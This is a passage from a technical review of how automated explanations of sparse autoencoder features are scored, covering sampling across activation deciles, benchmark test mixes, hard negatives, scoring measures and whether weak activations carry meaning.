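| Narrow | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.645 |
| Broad | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

If all the activating texts in the test come from the top decile, the narrow explanation has a balanced accuracy of (0.95 + 0.98)/2, or 0.965, and the broad one has 0.90. If the test takes equal numbers from all ten deciles, the broad explanation scores higher, at 0.875 against 0.81. The top-decile test overstates the narrow explanation's sensitivity by about 30 points and the broad one's by only 5.

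The order changes again when the explanations are ranked by precision. In a million ordinary texts, the scorer would find 645 of the 1,000 activating texts with the narrow explanation and raise 19,980 false alarms, a precision of about 3%. With the broad one, it would find 830 and raise 79,920 false alarms, a precision of about 1%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, would be 0.06 for the narrow explanation and 0.02 for the broad one. Including near-misses among the non-activating texts could change the order once more.

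Tests on strong activations remain common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, scores detection on top-activating texts against random ones. Tests with human judges can work the same way. He and colleagues gave annotators an explanation and two texts, one with a high activation and one with an activation of zero, and asked which was more likely to activate the feature. Suppose that annotators choose the text that fits the explanation and guess when both fit or neither does. If s is the explanation's sensitivity on high-activation texts and t is its specificity, the expected share of correct choices is

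st + ½[s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t] = (s + t)/2

This is the balanced accuracy on strong activations, so the narrow explanation would also score higher on the human test, 0.965 to 0.90. Paulo and colleagues similarly note that they would have missed the loss of sensitivity in explanations from top examples if they had scored only the most activating texts.

### Deciles, intervals and weighted draws

A test that samples from the whole range of activation can still give little weight to weak activations. Drawing ten texts from each decile gives every activating text the same chance of selection. If the ten texts come from each interval of equal width instead, strongly activating texts are more likely to be selected when few texts fall in the upper intervals.

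Suppose the activations of the invented feature follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of such a tail, and 1,000 texts activate it. The strongest activation would typically be about 7.5 times the average. If a researcher divides the range from zero to that maximum into ten equal intervals, the weakest interval holds about 530 texts and the strongest holds about one. A test that gives every interval equal weight counts that one text as heavily as all 530 texts in the weakest interval combined. The test may also be impossible to carry out if it requires ten different texts from each interval, because the strongest interval doesn't contain enough.

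Importance-weighted sampling draws each activating text with a probability proportional to its activation, without dividing the activations into intervals. A text with an activation of 6 is therefore three times as likely to enter the test as one with an activation of 2.

The next table applies these methods to the two invented explanations, on the assumption that sensitivity is constant within each decile.

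| Source of the activating texts | Share from the weaker half | Sensitivity, narrow | Sensitivity, broad | Balanced accuracy, narrow | Balanced accuracy, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top decile only | 0% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| Equal weight per interval | 9% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Proportional to activation | 15% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Equal weight per decile | 50% | 0.645 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

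The broad explanation wins only on the decile test. A paper could accurately describe any of the last three methods as sampling across the range of activation, so that description alone doesn't show that a test can penalise a narrow explanation.

Intervals are still the better choice for studying how a feature's meaning changes with strength. The top decile of the invented feature runs from 2.3 to 7.5 times the average activation and would lump all those texts together, while the intervals divide the same range into seven. That is presumably why Bricken and colleagues used intervals, and why EleutherAI plotted its three example features in twenty of them. The trouble starts only when someone averages the intervals into a single score. Weighting each interval by its share of the activating texts fixes this:

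S = Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ

where Sⱼ is the sensitivity in interval j and wⱼ is the fraction of activating texts that fall in it. For the narrow explanation, this brings the average back from 0.88 to 0.645.

Even a test on all ten deciles can't show whether an explanation is right about which texts activate the feature more strongly if the scorer answers only yes or no. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests this with 80 synthetic features. Each has two explanations that agree on which scenes activate the feature, but one reverses the strong and middling activations. The paper's own scoring method, DAME, takes activation strength into account. Its rate of preferring the correct explanation, with credit for ties, was 42 percentage points higher than that of yes-or-no detection and 76 points higher than that of an adapted version of fuzzing. It was only 12 points higher than that of a simpler method that sorts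 activations into a few levels, so most of the benefit came from distinguishing strong from middling activations at all.

For a feature like the one for the *Titanic*, the explanations "the *Titanic* and other voyages" and "the *Titanic* and, more weakly, other voyages" could get the same detection score, although only the second describes how the activation varies.

### The fourteen texts of SAEBench

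*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, one of which scores explanations. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation from the top-activating texts and others sampled in proportion to their activation. It then uses the explanation to predict which of 14 new texts activate the feature. Ten of these are random, two are top-activating and two are sampled in proportion to their activation.

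The score is plain accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls it "average precision", but writes it out as

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of test texts, yₘ records whether the feature fires on text m, ŷₘ is the scorer's answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree. Since a random text seldom activates a sparse feature, a scorer that answered "no" every time would score about 10/14, or 71%.

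Weak activations barely affect this score. If activations follow the exponential distribution, about 15% of importance-weighted draws come from the weaker half, an average of 0.3 of the 14 texts. An explanation that missed every activation in that half would lose about 0.02 on average. In the invented example, the narrow explanation would beat the broad one 0.95 to 0.91, mostly because ten of the 14 texts measure specificity.

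The choice of test examples also affects comparisons between SAEs. If the test uses mostly top-activating examples, an SAE whose features fire on noise at low activations would lose few points for it, and could look as interpretable as one whose weak activations are meaningful.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports following SAEBench's defaults but lists a very different mix of test examples: two top-activating texts, ten importance-weighted ones and two random ones. With that mix, a scorer that always answered "yes" would get about 86%, and the broad explanation would win by 0.87 to 0.86. The margin is tiny, but the mix in Karvonen and colleagues' paper produces the opposite order. Scores from the two mixes shouldn't be compared, even though both papers describe the procedure as SAEBench's.

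### When the test matches the explainer's examples

Paulo and colleagues drew the examples for their standard test from deciles of the activation distribution, so a narrow explanation could lose points. But this also matched the test to the examples used to write their stratified explanations, which gave those explanations an advantage that EleutherAI had noted in its own earlier comparison. A comparison on one test can't separate this advantage from a general improvement in the explanations.

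A two-by-two design can. The researcher writes one explanation of each feature from top examples and one from stratified examples, then scores both on both kinds of test, with the same scorer and the same non-activating texts. If the narrow and broad explanations of the invented feature came from these two samples, the results would be:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Test on the top decile | Test on all deciles |
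|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.965 | 0.81 |
| Stratified | 0.90 | 0.875 |

In this example, both rows average 0.89, so the choice of examples shown to the explainer has almost no effect on the overall score. Matching those examples to the test examples has a larger effect: the two matched cells (0.965 and 0.875) average about six points higher than the two mismatched ones (0.81 and 0.90). Neither sample produces better explanations overall, but explanations from each sample score higher than the other's on test examples chosen the same way.

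Real results could differ. If stratified explanations scored higher on both tests, they would be better regardless of which test is fair. If each kind of explanation scored higher on its own test, the choice would depend on what the explanation is for.

The medians that Paulo and colleagues published fill only the right-hand column. In their accuracy results by decile, explanations from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts, and wider sampling sometimes lowered accuracy on the strongest activations. Both findings suggest that explanations from top examples would do relatively better on a top-decile test, and perhaps win it. Anyone with the scorer's individual answers could calculate the left-hand column without collecting new ones, because the standard test already includes ten texts from the top decile and 100 non-activating texts for each of more than 500 features.

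Part of the matching advantage is legitimate. Someone who wants to know everything that activates a feature should test on every level of activation, and an explainer given weak examples does better on that test because those examples contain relevant information. The advantage is more suspect if it comes from accidents of the corpus. If most of the texts about buffers in one corpus concern chemistry, an explanation that mentions chemistry will score well on other texts from that corpus but may fail elsewhere. The two-by-two design doesn't rule this out when all the texts come from one source, but a third test on a different corpus would help.

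### Which measures detect missing and extra labels

The measure also matters, because the same answers can score well on one measure and badly on another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two sanity checks for measures. It treats an explanation as a list of labels, one per input, that record whether the concept is present. Each check deliberately damages a correct list and tests whether the score falls.

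The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which is like describing a neuron for cats as a neuron for black cats. The extra-labels test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which is like describing a neuron for dogs as a neuron for animals. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, on both real and simulated neurons.

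Only five of the 18 measures passed: F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both tests. Precision failed the missing-labels test, while sensitivity and balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels test. The failures are worst for rare features. The table gives the drop in score for a simulated unit that fires on 1 input in 1,000, with every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

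| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Correlation, top-and-random set | 0.39 | 0.0002 |

Balanced accuracy barely falls for the same reason that specificity barely fell in the "stop" example. In a million inputs, the extra labels add about 1,000 false positives among 999,000 non-activating inputs, which lowers specificity by 0.1 percentage points and balanced accuracy by half that. Almost all the tests in this dispute use balanced accuracy or something close to it, so they can barely detect an explanation twice as broad as it should be.

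Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, instead of random labels. Their description of the results as essentially identical is fair for the measures that passed, but not for balanced accuracy, which detected the overly broad category for 65% of the neurons, compared with none when the extra labels were random. A real category such as "animals" can contain far more than twice as many inputs as "dogs", so the mistake is easier to detect. Balanced accuracy can therefore catch very broad explanations, although it is poor at catching slightly broad ones.

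Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples but failed the extra-labels test on top-and-random sets, which combined 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% with 25 random ones. When 1 in 1,000 inputs carries an extra label, the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs does is about 2.5%. In the simulation, the score fell in only 2.7% of trials, because the sets almost never contained an extra label.

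Top-and-random sampling also did badly in a separate experiment on neurons whose meaning was known in advance, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88, the best of any measure, and correlation on top-and-random sets scored 0.66. Some of that gap may be because the top-and-random sets had only 50 inputs.

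The sanity checks are less informative about the narrow explanations that top examples produce. The missing-labels test removes labels at random, so half the strong activations lose theirs, and top-and-random correlation seems very good at detecting this in the table. An explanation written from top examples instead keeps the labels on strong activations and misses mostly weak ones, which a top-and-random set rarely includes. The simulated units were also either on or off, so they had no weak activations to miss. A top-and-random metric could therefore pass the missing-labels test and still overlook the loss of sensitivity that Paulo and colleagues found.

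Even the measures that passed can disagree about weak activations. Suppose a rare feature has exponentially distributed activations, and an explanation labels a share k of the activating texts and nothing else. If those texts account for a share w of the total activation, the explanation's correlation with the feature is about w/√(2k).

| Texts that the explanation labels | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
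| All activating texts | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| The stronger half | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| The top decile | 0.18 | 0.74 |

F1 ranks the complete explanation first, while correlation ranks it last, below an explanation that misses 90% of the activating texts. A "yes" label predicts the same activation for a weakly activating text as for a very strongly activating one, and this error lowers the correlation. Only a scorer that predicted the strength of each activation, rather than answering yes or no, could avoid the problem. F1 
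depends on the cutoff for counting a text as active. Oikarinen and colleagues count only a chosen top fraction of activations, and if that fraction is small, labelling weakly activating texts "yes" lowers F1 too.

### Correcting a biased sample

Oversampling strong activations is a sensible way to save money, and it need not bias the result if the researcher corrects for it afterwards. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for neurons in vision models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. The later version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, says that existing crowd-sourced evaluations typically show raters only the images that activate a neuron most. This measures only sensitivity to strong activations.

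They wanted the correlation over all images instead, but having three people rate every image for one explanation would have cost about $600. A small random sample wouldn't have worked either, because it would often contain no image of the concept. They therefore drew images with a probability that depends on both the activation and a cheap model's guess about whether the concept is present:

q(x) ∝ |a(x) · ĉ(x) + ε|

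Here a(x) is the activation on image x and ĉ(x) is the guess, both rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one, and ε is a small constant meant to give every image some chance of selection. The researchers then multiply each sampled image's contribution to the result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of drawing the image in a uniform sample. An image that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a uniform sample counts a tenth as much, so the oversampling cancels out on average.

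This method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, both in simulations and with real raters on five neurons. A better way of combining ratings from several people reduced the number needed by another factor of about five. Together the two methods cut the cost of the full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

SAEBench uses importance weighting without such a correction, so strong activations stay overrepresented in the score. Adding one would be simple, but it wouldn't help much with only two weighted texts per feature. If texts are sampled in proportion to their activation, a text with a hundredth of the average activation will rarely be sampled, and when it is, it has to count a hundred times as much as an average one. A few such texts would dominate the result. Sampling equally from deciles is a more practical way to estimate sensitivity over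 all activating texts, because every text already has the right weight.

### How many texts a decile needs

Ten texts per decile are too few to measure one feature's sensitivity in that decile precisely. The standard error is √(s(1 − s)/10), which is about 0.14 when the true sensitivity s is 0.75. For the invented feature, the difference between 0.31 and 0.77 in the weakest decile is a little more than twice its standard error and would probably be detectable, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 in the ninth decile would be too small to detect.

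Pooling all the texts gives a more reliable answer. With 100 activating texts spread across the deciles and 100 non-activating ones, the difference in balanced accuracy between the narrow and broad explanations has a standard error of about 0.03, if the scorer's mistakes are independent. The true difference is 0.06, so the test would rank the explanations in the wrong order about one time in forty. On SAEBench's 14 texts, the narrow explanation scores higher on average, but under the same assumption the broad one would beat it about 18% of the time and tie with it another 29%. A SAEBench score is therefore weak evidence about any single feature and is more useful as an average over the 1,000 features the benchmark samples.

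Averaging over many features also makes the decile curves readable. Over 500 features, the sampling error in each decile falls from 0.14 to about 0.006. Differences between features add some uncertainty, but much of it cancels when both explanations describe the same features. A gap of a few points between the two averaged curves can then be real, even though the curves for a single feature would be too noisy to show it.

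However, testing more features does not reduce bias. If all 500 resembled the invented one, a test on the top decile would favour the narrow explanations by 6.5 points with a very small standard error, which would make the mistake look more convincing than it would on a single feature.

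## Whether narrow explanations stay specific against close counterexamples

Explanations written from top examples miss more of the weak activations, but they also produced fewer false positives in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. This is the main measured advantage of top examples, but it was tested only on random non-activating texts, most of which have nothing to do with the feature. An explanation can rule out nearly all of these and still be wrong about non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones.

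### Why random texts are easy to reject

The feature in the invented example fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Random negatives seldom contain "stop", so they rarely reveal that the explanation "the word stop" is too broad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses only ten random negatives per feature, which makes them even less likely to reveal the error. The next table shows what happens if a researcher replaces the random texts with texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature.

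| Explanation | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, "stop" negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "The word stop after don't" | 80% | 80% |

The broad explanation scores better than the narrow one on the first test but worse on the second. Harder negatives could therefore increase the advantage of top examples, provided that the explanations based on those examples are narrow in a way that excludes the negatives.

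The results on random texts don't show whether narrow explanations stay specific against close counterexamples. A scorer will seldom accept a random text unless the explanation is very vague, like the one about prepositions and articles for the food feature. Explanations from top examples may have higher specificity only because fewer of them are that vague. Top examples and samples from the whole distribution both consist of activating texts, so neither shows the explainer where a feature stops firing.

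### Texts that activate a similar feature

Large SAEs often split one concept among several features with similar directions, so texts that activate one of them can serve as close counterexamples for another. In 2024, EleutherAI researchers found the ten features with the most similar decoder directions to each feature and used those neighbours' top-activating texts as the non-activating examples. Balanced accuracy on detection fell from over 80% to about chance, but rose again when they used more distant neighbours.

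Similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI didn't remove such cases, so some of its "non-activating" texts did activate the feature. These mislabelled texts probably don't explain the whole drop. Suppose a scorer has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and accepts mislabelled texts as often as other activating ones. Its balanced accuracy would fall from 80% to 65% if half the negatives were mislabelled, and to 50% only if all of them were.

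*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by using as hard negatives only texts on which a similar feature fires and the feature itself doesn't. For each feature, one language model wrote a one-sentence explanation, and another used it to score up to 50 activating texts, 50 random negatives and up to 50 hard negatives. The reported score is the probability that the scorer rates an activating text above a non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the averages for 100 randomly chosen features from a standard sparse autoencoder on each model.

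| Model | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
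| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Every score was lower on hard negatives. On average, the explanations lost 30% to 39% of their lead over chance, but they still did clearly better than chance, unlike in EleutherAI's test.

Some differences also disappeared on hard negatives. With Qwen explaining and Mistral scoring, the average on random negatives was 3.5 points higher than with the roles reversed, but on hard negatives the averages were the same. When Qwen explained, Gemma-2-9B led GPT-2 by eight points on random negatives but had no lead on hard ones. With only 100 features per model, some of this could be chance. Still, an advantage on random texts need not carry over to close counterexamples, so an advantage from using top examples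 might not either. The experiment can't test this, because every explanation came from the same mix of top examples and examples from each quartile.

SAE quality also matters. The study tested the 100 features whose removal most damaged each model's predictions. In GPT-2, with Qwen writing the explanations, their explanations scored 0.470 on random negatives and 0.411 on hard ones, both below chance. Many of these features only reconstruct one dominant direction in the model's activations. When the researchers removed that direction before training the SAE, explanations of the most important features scored 0.727 and 0.633.

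Even labels written by people may fail to separate similar features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. These came from two models and 18 layers, and a shared label does little harm when the features belong to different SAEs. But the annotators' notes, such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts", show that some of the features were more specific than the label.

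McCann proposes giving the scorer pairs of texts, one that activates the feature but not a neighbouring feature, and one that activates the neighbour but not the feature. The explanation gets a point when the scorer rates the first text higher. If "plural nouns" is true of both features, it should score about 0.5, however well it does against random text. McCann hasn't run this test. McCann also describes a related proposal by Ma and colleagues, which uses non-activating texts similar in meaning to the activating ones.

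### Texts just below the firing threshold

Researchers can also find near-misses using the feature's pre-activations, the values the SAE computes for each token before ReLU sets negative ones to zero. A pre-activation just below zero means that the token almost activated the feature. A researcher could rank the non-activating texts by their highest pre-activation and test the explanation on the highest-ranked ones. Neither EleutherAI nor *Massive Activations* used such negatives.

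Texts that fall just below the threshold may be less useful as counterexamples than they sound. In the earlier invented example, one text in 1,000 contains the concept, real instances average 5, interference averages 0, and the feature fires above 4. About 1,450 of the million texts have values between 3 and 4. Of these, 91% lack the concept and come close to the threshold through interference alone, so they resemble the activating texts no more than random texts do. The other 9% contain the concept, so a scorer with a perfect explanation would accept them and lose points for it.

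The method would work better for a concept that comes in degrees. If a feature fires on furious letters and almost fires on mildly irritated ones, the irritated letters are the close counterexamples needed to test the explanation "angry letters."

### Texts written to fit the explanation

A language model can try to write false alarms, which are texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. In generation scoring, EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each explanation and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the 300 explanations tested, the texts didn't activate it. EleutherAI suggests that either the model wrote poor texts or the explanations left out necessary context, as the explanation "the word stop" does.

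This test can't penalise a narrow explanation for what it leaves out, and it doesn't reliably detect explanations that are too broad. If a feature activates only on "don't stop" but is explained as activating on "stop", a model asked to write sentences with "stop" might happen to write "don't stop" most of the time, and the explanation would still score well.

He and colleagues add a second set of texts. From the same explanation, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature strongly and others that should activate it only weakly. The score is

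ΔA = A_high − A_low

where each term is the average, over the texts in one set, of the highest activation on any token. A precise explanation should produce a large difference. But if the model writes about the weather when it needs a low-activation text for the "stop" feature, the second set is as easy as random text. EleutherAI considered a similar idea and noted that models aren't good at writing text that almost contains a concept. The score also depends on the size of the activations, so it rewards an explanation for describing the strongest ones.

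### Telling a poor description from a poor feature

When an explanation fails one of these tests, the problem may be with the feature rather than the explanation. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to tell these two cases apart using four measures, each of which normally ranges from 0 to 1.

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the description, and the measure is how well the feature's activation separates them from random natural texts.
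- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural texts from several activation levels as clearly containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it. Leaving out the partial cases, the measure is how well activation separates the other two groups.
- Purity: this uses the same ratings, but measures whether the strongest activations are exclusively on texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness: the researchers change the feature's activation and measure how much more often the concept appears in the model's output.

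The clarity and responsiveness scores are each |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. If random texts never activate the feature and ties count as half, clarity equals the share of the written texts that activate it.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". A model given that description will write about ordinary belts, which don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. This pattern indicates a sound feature with an imprecise description. Another feature has low purity even though its description names the main concept, and Puri and colleagues conclude that this feature has several meanings.

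That conclusion is less secure because, by their definition, a feature that responds to two unrelated things can still score well on purity if the description includes both. Low purity could therefore mean that the description is incomplete, which is the usual criticism of explanations based on top examples.

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 features at a time from one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Features and source of the descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
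|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Faithfulness was low throughout, at 0.13 to 0.17 for the SAE features and about 0.01 for the neurons.

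The SAE features were purer than the neurons, but their descriptions were less clear. Clarity was 11 to 14 points lower in the larger SAE than in the smaller one, while purity was only 3 or 4 points lower, so most of the drop in clarity seems to come from the descriptions. Puri and colleagues suspect that explainers struggle to express the finer concepts a larger SAE learns.

All the descriptions in the table came from top-activating texts, so an explainer can evidently read only strong activations and still write something too broad, such as "belt". Top examples limit what an explanation covers, but they don't guarantee that it names the right context.

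High simulation scores didn't guarantee specific explanations either. Among neuron descriptions for a Llama model, the 10% with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

In FADE's clarity test, Puri and colleagues use random natural texts rather than near-misses because telling a model to avoid a concept can prime it with that concept. The test can show that "belt" is a poor explanation, since texts written to match it fail to activate the feature, but it can't show how a scorer would handle a real text about belts.

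### Features that miss their own concept

A feature may also fail to activate on a text that contains its concept, and rewording the explanation cannot fix this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines feature sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. The sensitivity of an explanation, by contrast, is the share of activating texts that a scorer recognises using the explanation. Measuring feature sensitivity requires neither an explanation nor a scorer.

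Tian and colleagues collected 15 activating examples per feature from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were top-activating and five were sampled in proportion to activation, each with ten tokens of context on either side. They gave these to GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote ten new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to overly general descriptions, a problem Puri and colleagues also found with a different method.

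Most features had high sensitivity. In a set of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger in a second collection, which covered seven types of SAE. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Those 82 are only 6% of the high-scoring features, though Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

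The new texts might have failed because they didn't resemble the examples, so Tian and colleagues ran a blind check in which human annotators compared each of 102 texts with a feature's activating examples. Sixty-two were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 had been written for other features. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts, and called only one "unrelated". The sample is small, but it gives good reason to think that the failures were usually due to the features rather than the texts.

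The averages cover only features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still activated on at least 90% of the shortened examples. These two filters removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest, so rare features and those that depend on long contexts are mostly missing. Eight of the highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, but three of them may have scored zero only because the new texts began with the word that should have activated the feature, leaving no context before it.

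Low feature sensitivity limits how precise an explanation can be. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction f of the texts that contain a concept and on no other texts. An explanation that names the concept exactly has a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of f. If f is 0.2, four out of five texts that fit the explanation are false alarms. On a test whose negatives all contain the concept, the explanation's specificity would be zero.

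*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one known cause of such silence, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. A text about algebra should activate both. But training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so it can build the mathematics direction into the algebra feature and use only that one. The algebra feature then represents both concepts, while the mathematics feature fires on geometry but not on algebra. The study found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing their size or sparsity wasn't enough to prevent it. The Arabic feature that missed the prefix "al-" while another Arabic feature fired may be a similar case.

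Absorption also affects tests that take counterexamples from similar features. If the original directions for mathematics and algebra have equal length and are at right angles, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mathematics direction. The algebra feature is then a close neighbour of the mathematics feature, so its texts are likely to become hard negatives. A scorer given the explanation "mathematics" will accept these texts and lose points, although the explanation is reasonable. Absorption may cause some of the drop on hard negatives in *Massive Activations*.

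### Comparing top and stratified explanations on hard negatives

EleutherAI, *Massive Activations* and FADE each provide part of what a direct comparison needs, but none scores explanations from top examples and explanations from stratified examples on the same hard negatives. In their image experiment, Gu and colleagues tested explanations from top examples on pairs of very similar images, but they did not test explanations from stratified examples.

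The published examples suggest that narrow explanations could stay specific against close counterexamples for some features but not others. For the food feature, the explanation from the wider sample was so vague that it would probably fail on near-misses as badly as it failed on random text, and the explanation from top examples would do better. For the buffer feature, the wider sample might do better. The explanation from top examples described something that separates or protects one thing from another, which also fits a firewall or a garden hedge. If the feature follows the spelling "buff", it wouldn't fire on either. The wider sample's explanation includes "buff" and Buffy, which might help the scorer, but it also includes zones and cushions, which could cause false alarms too.

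It is therefore unknown whether explanations from top examples remain more specific when tested on close counterexamples, or whether they score higher mostly because fewer of them are vague. Testing this by scoring two explanations for each of 500 features on 50 hard negatives would cost about $3 at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection. Someone would also have to read a sample of the scorer's false positives, because some of those texts will contain the concept even though the feature did not activate on them.

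## Whether weak activations carry meaning and affect the model

If a feature's weak activations are noise, an explanation loses nothing by missing them. That depends partly on whether the texts that produce them relate to the feature's concept. Whether weak activations change what the network does is a separate question. A weak activation that reflects the concept might have no effect if later layers respond only to larger values, while one that is noise might still have an effect, because later layers receive the same number whatever caused it.

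### Three accounts of a weak activation

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a feature of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. If a feature like this fires weakly on a text that doesn't mention the bridge, there are three main accounts of why:

- Interference: the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and small contributions from unrelated directions happen to add up to a positive value. Advocates of top examples assume this when they calculate that most weak activations are noise.
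- A weaker instance: the text is about something related, such as another bridge or another San Francisco landmark.
- A second concept: the text is about something unrelated that the feature also represents, but at a lower level of activation.

All three can produce the same decile curve. In a hypothetical version of the bridge feature, 30% of the texts in the weakest decile mention the bridge, 65% in the fifth and all of them in the strongest. If a scorer accepts 95% of the texts that fit an explanation and 2% of those that don't, the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" has a sensitivity of 30% in the weakest decile, 62% in the fifth and 95% in the strongest, whatever the remaining texts are about.

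A researcher could tell the accounts apart by giving the explainer only the weakly activating texts that don't mention the bridge, then scoring the new explanation on every decile.

| What the remaining texts are | Likely new explanation | Weakest decile | Fifth decile | Strongest decile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | A guess that fits almost nothing | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Weaker instances | "Bridges and famous landmarks" | 95% | 95% | 95% |
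| A second concept | "Tax forms" | 67% | 35% | 2% |

The new explanation also has to reject non-activating texts, since "any text at all" would score well in every decile.

Paulo and colleagues didn't test explanations written from weak examples alone. Every kind of explanation they tested was less accurate toward the weaker activation deciles, which fits interference. But accuracy fell less for explanations written from wider samples, which interference alone can't account for. Their curves average over hundreds of features, so weak activations may come mostly from interference in some features and from weaker instances of the main concept or a second concept in others.

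Templeton and colleagues also raise the possibility that the strength of an activation represents the model's confidence that a concept is present. If so, activations in a decile where 30% of the texts mention the bridge could indicate a 30% chance that a text is about the bridge, which is useful information that the model might act on. The same percentage would appear if the activations on the other 70% of texts were interference. Only a test of what the model does with the activation could distinguish these two cases.

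### Rating texts against a feature's label

Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's label fits the texts that activate it. They used about 1,000 activations per feature and the following scale:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text.
- 1: the feature is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the marked text.
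- 2: the feature is loosely related to the marked text, or related to the context near it.
- 3: the feature cleanly identifies the marked text.

The middle scores make this scale more informative than a yes-or-no test. In a yes-or-no test, a scorer given the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" should answer no for both a text about Alcatraz and a text about tax law. On this scale, the Alcatraz text might get a 1 or a 2, while the tax text should get a 0. However, the scale can't distinguish interference from a second concept, because both would get a 0.

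Scaling Monosemanticity rated how well texts fitted the labels of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, texts with strong activations fitted the label very well, and the fit loosened as the activation weakened. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar decline when a person rated features at different intervals of activation strength.

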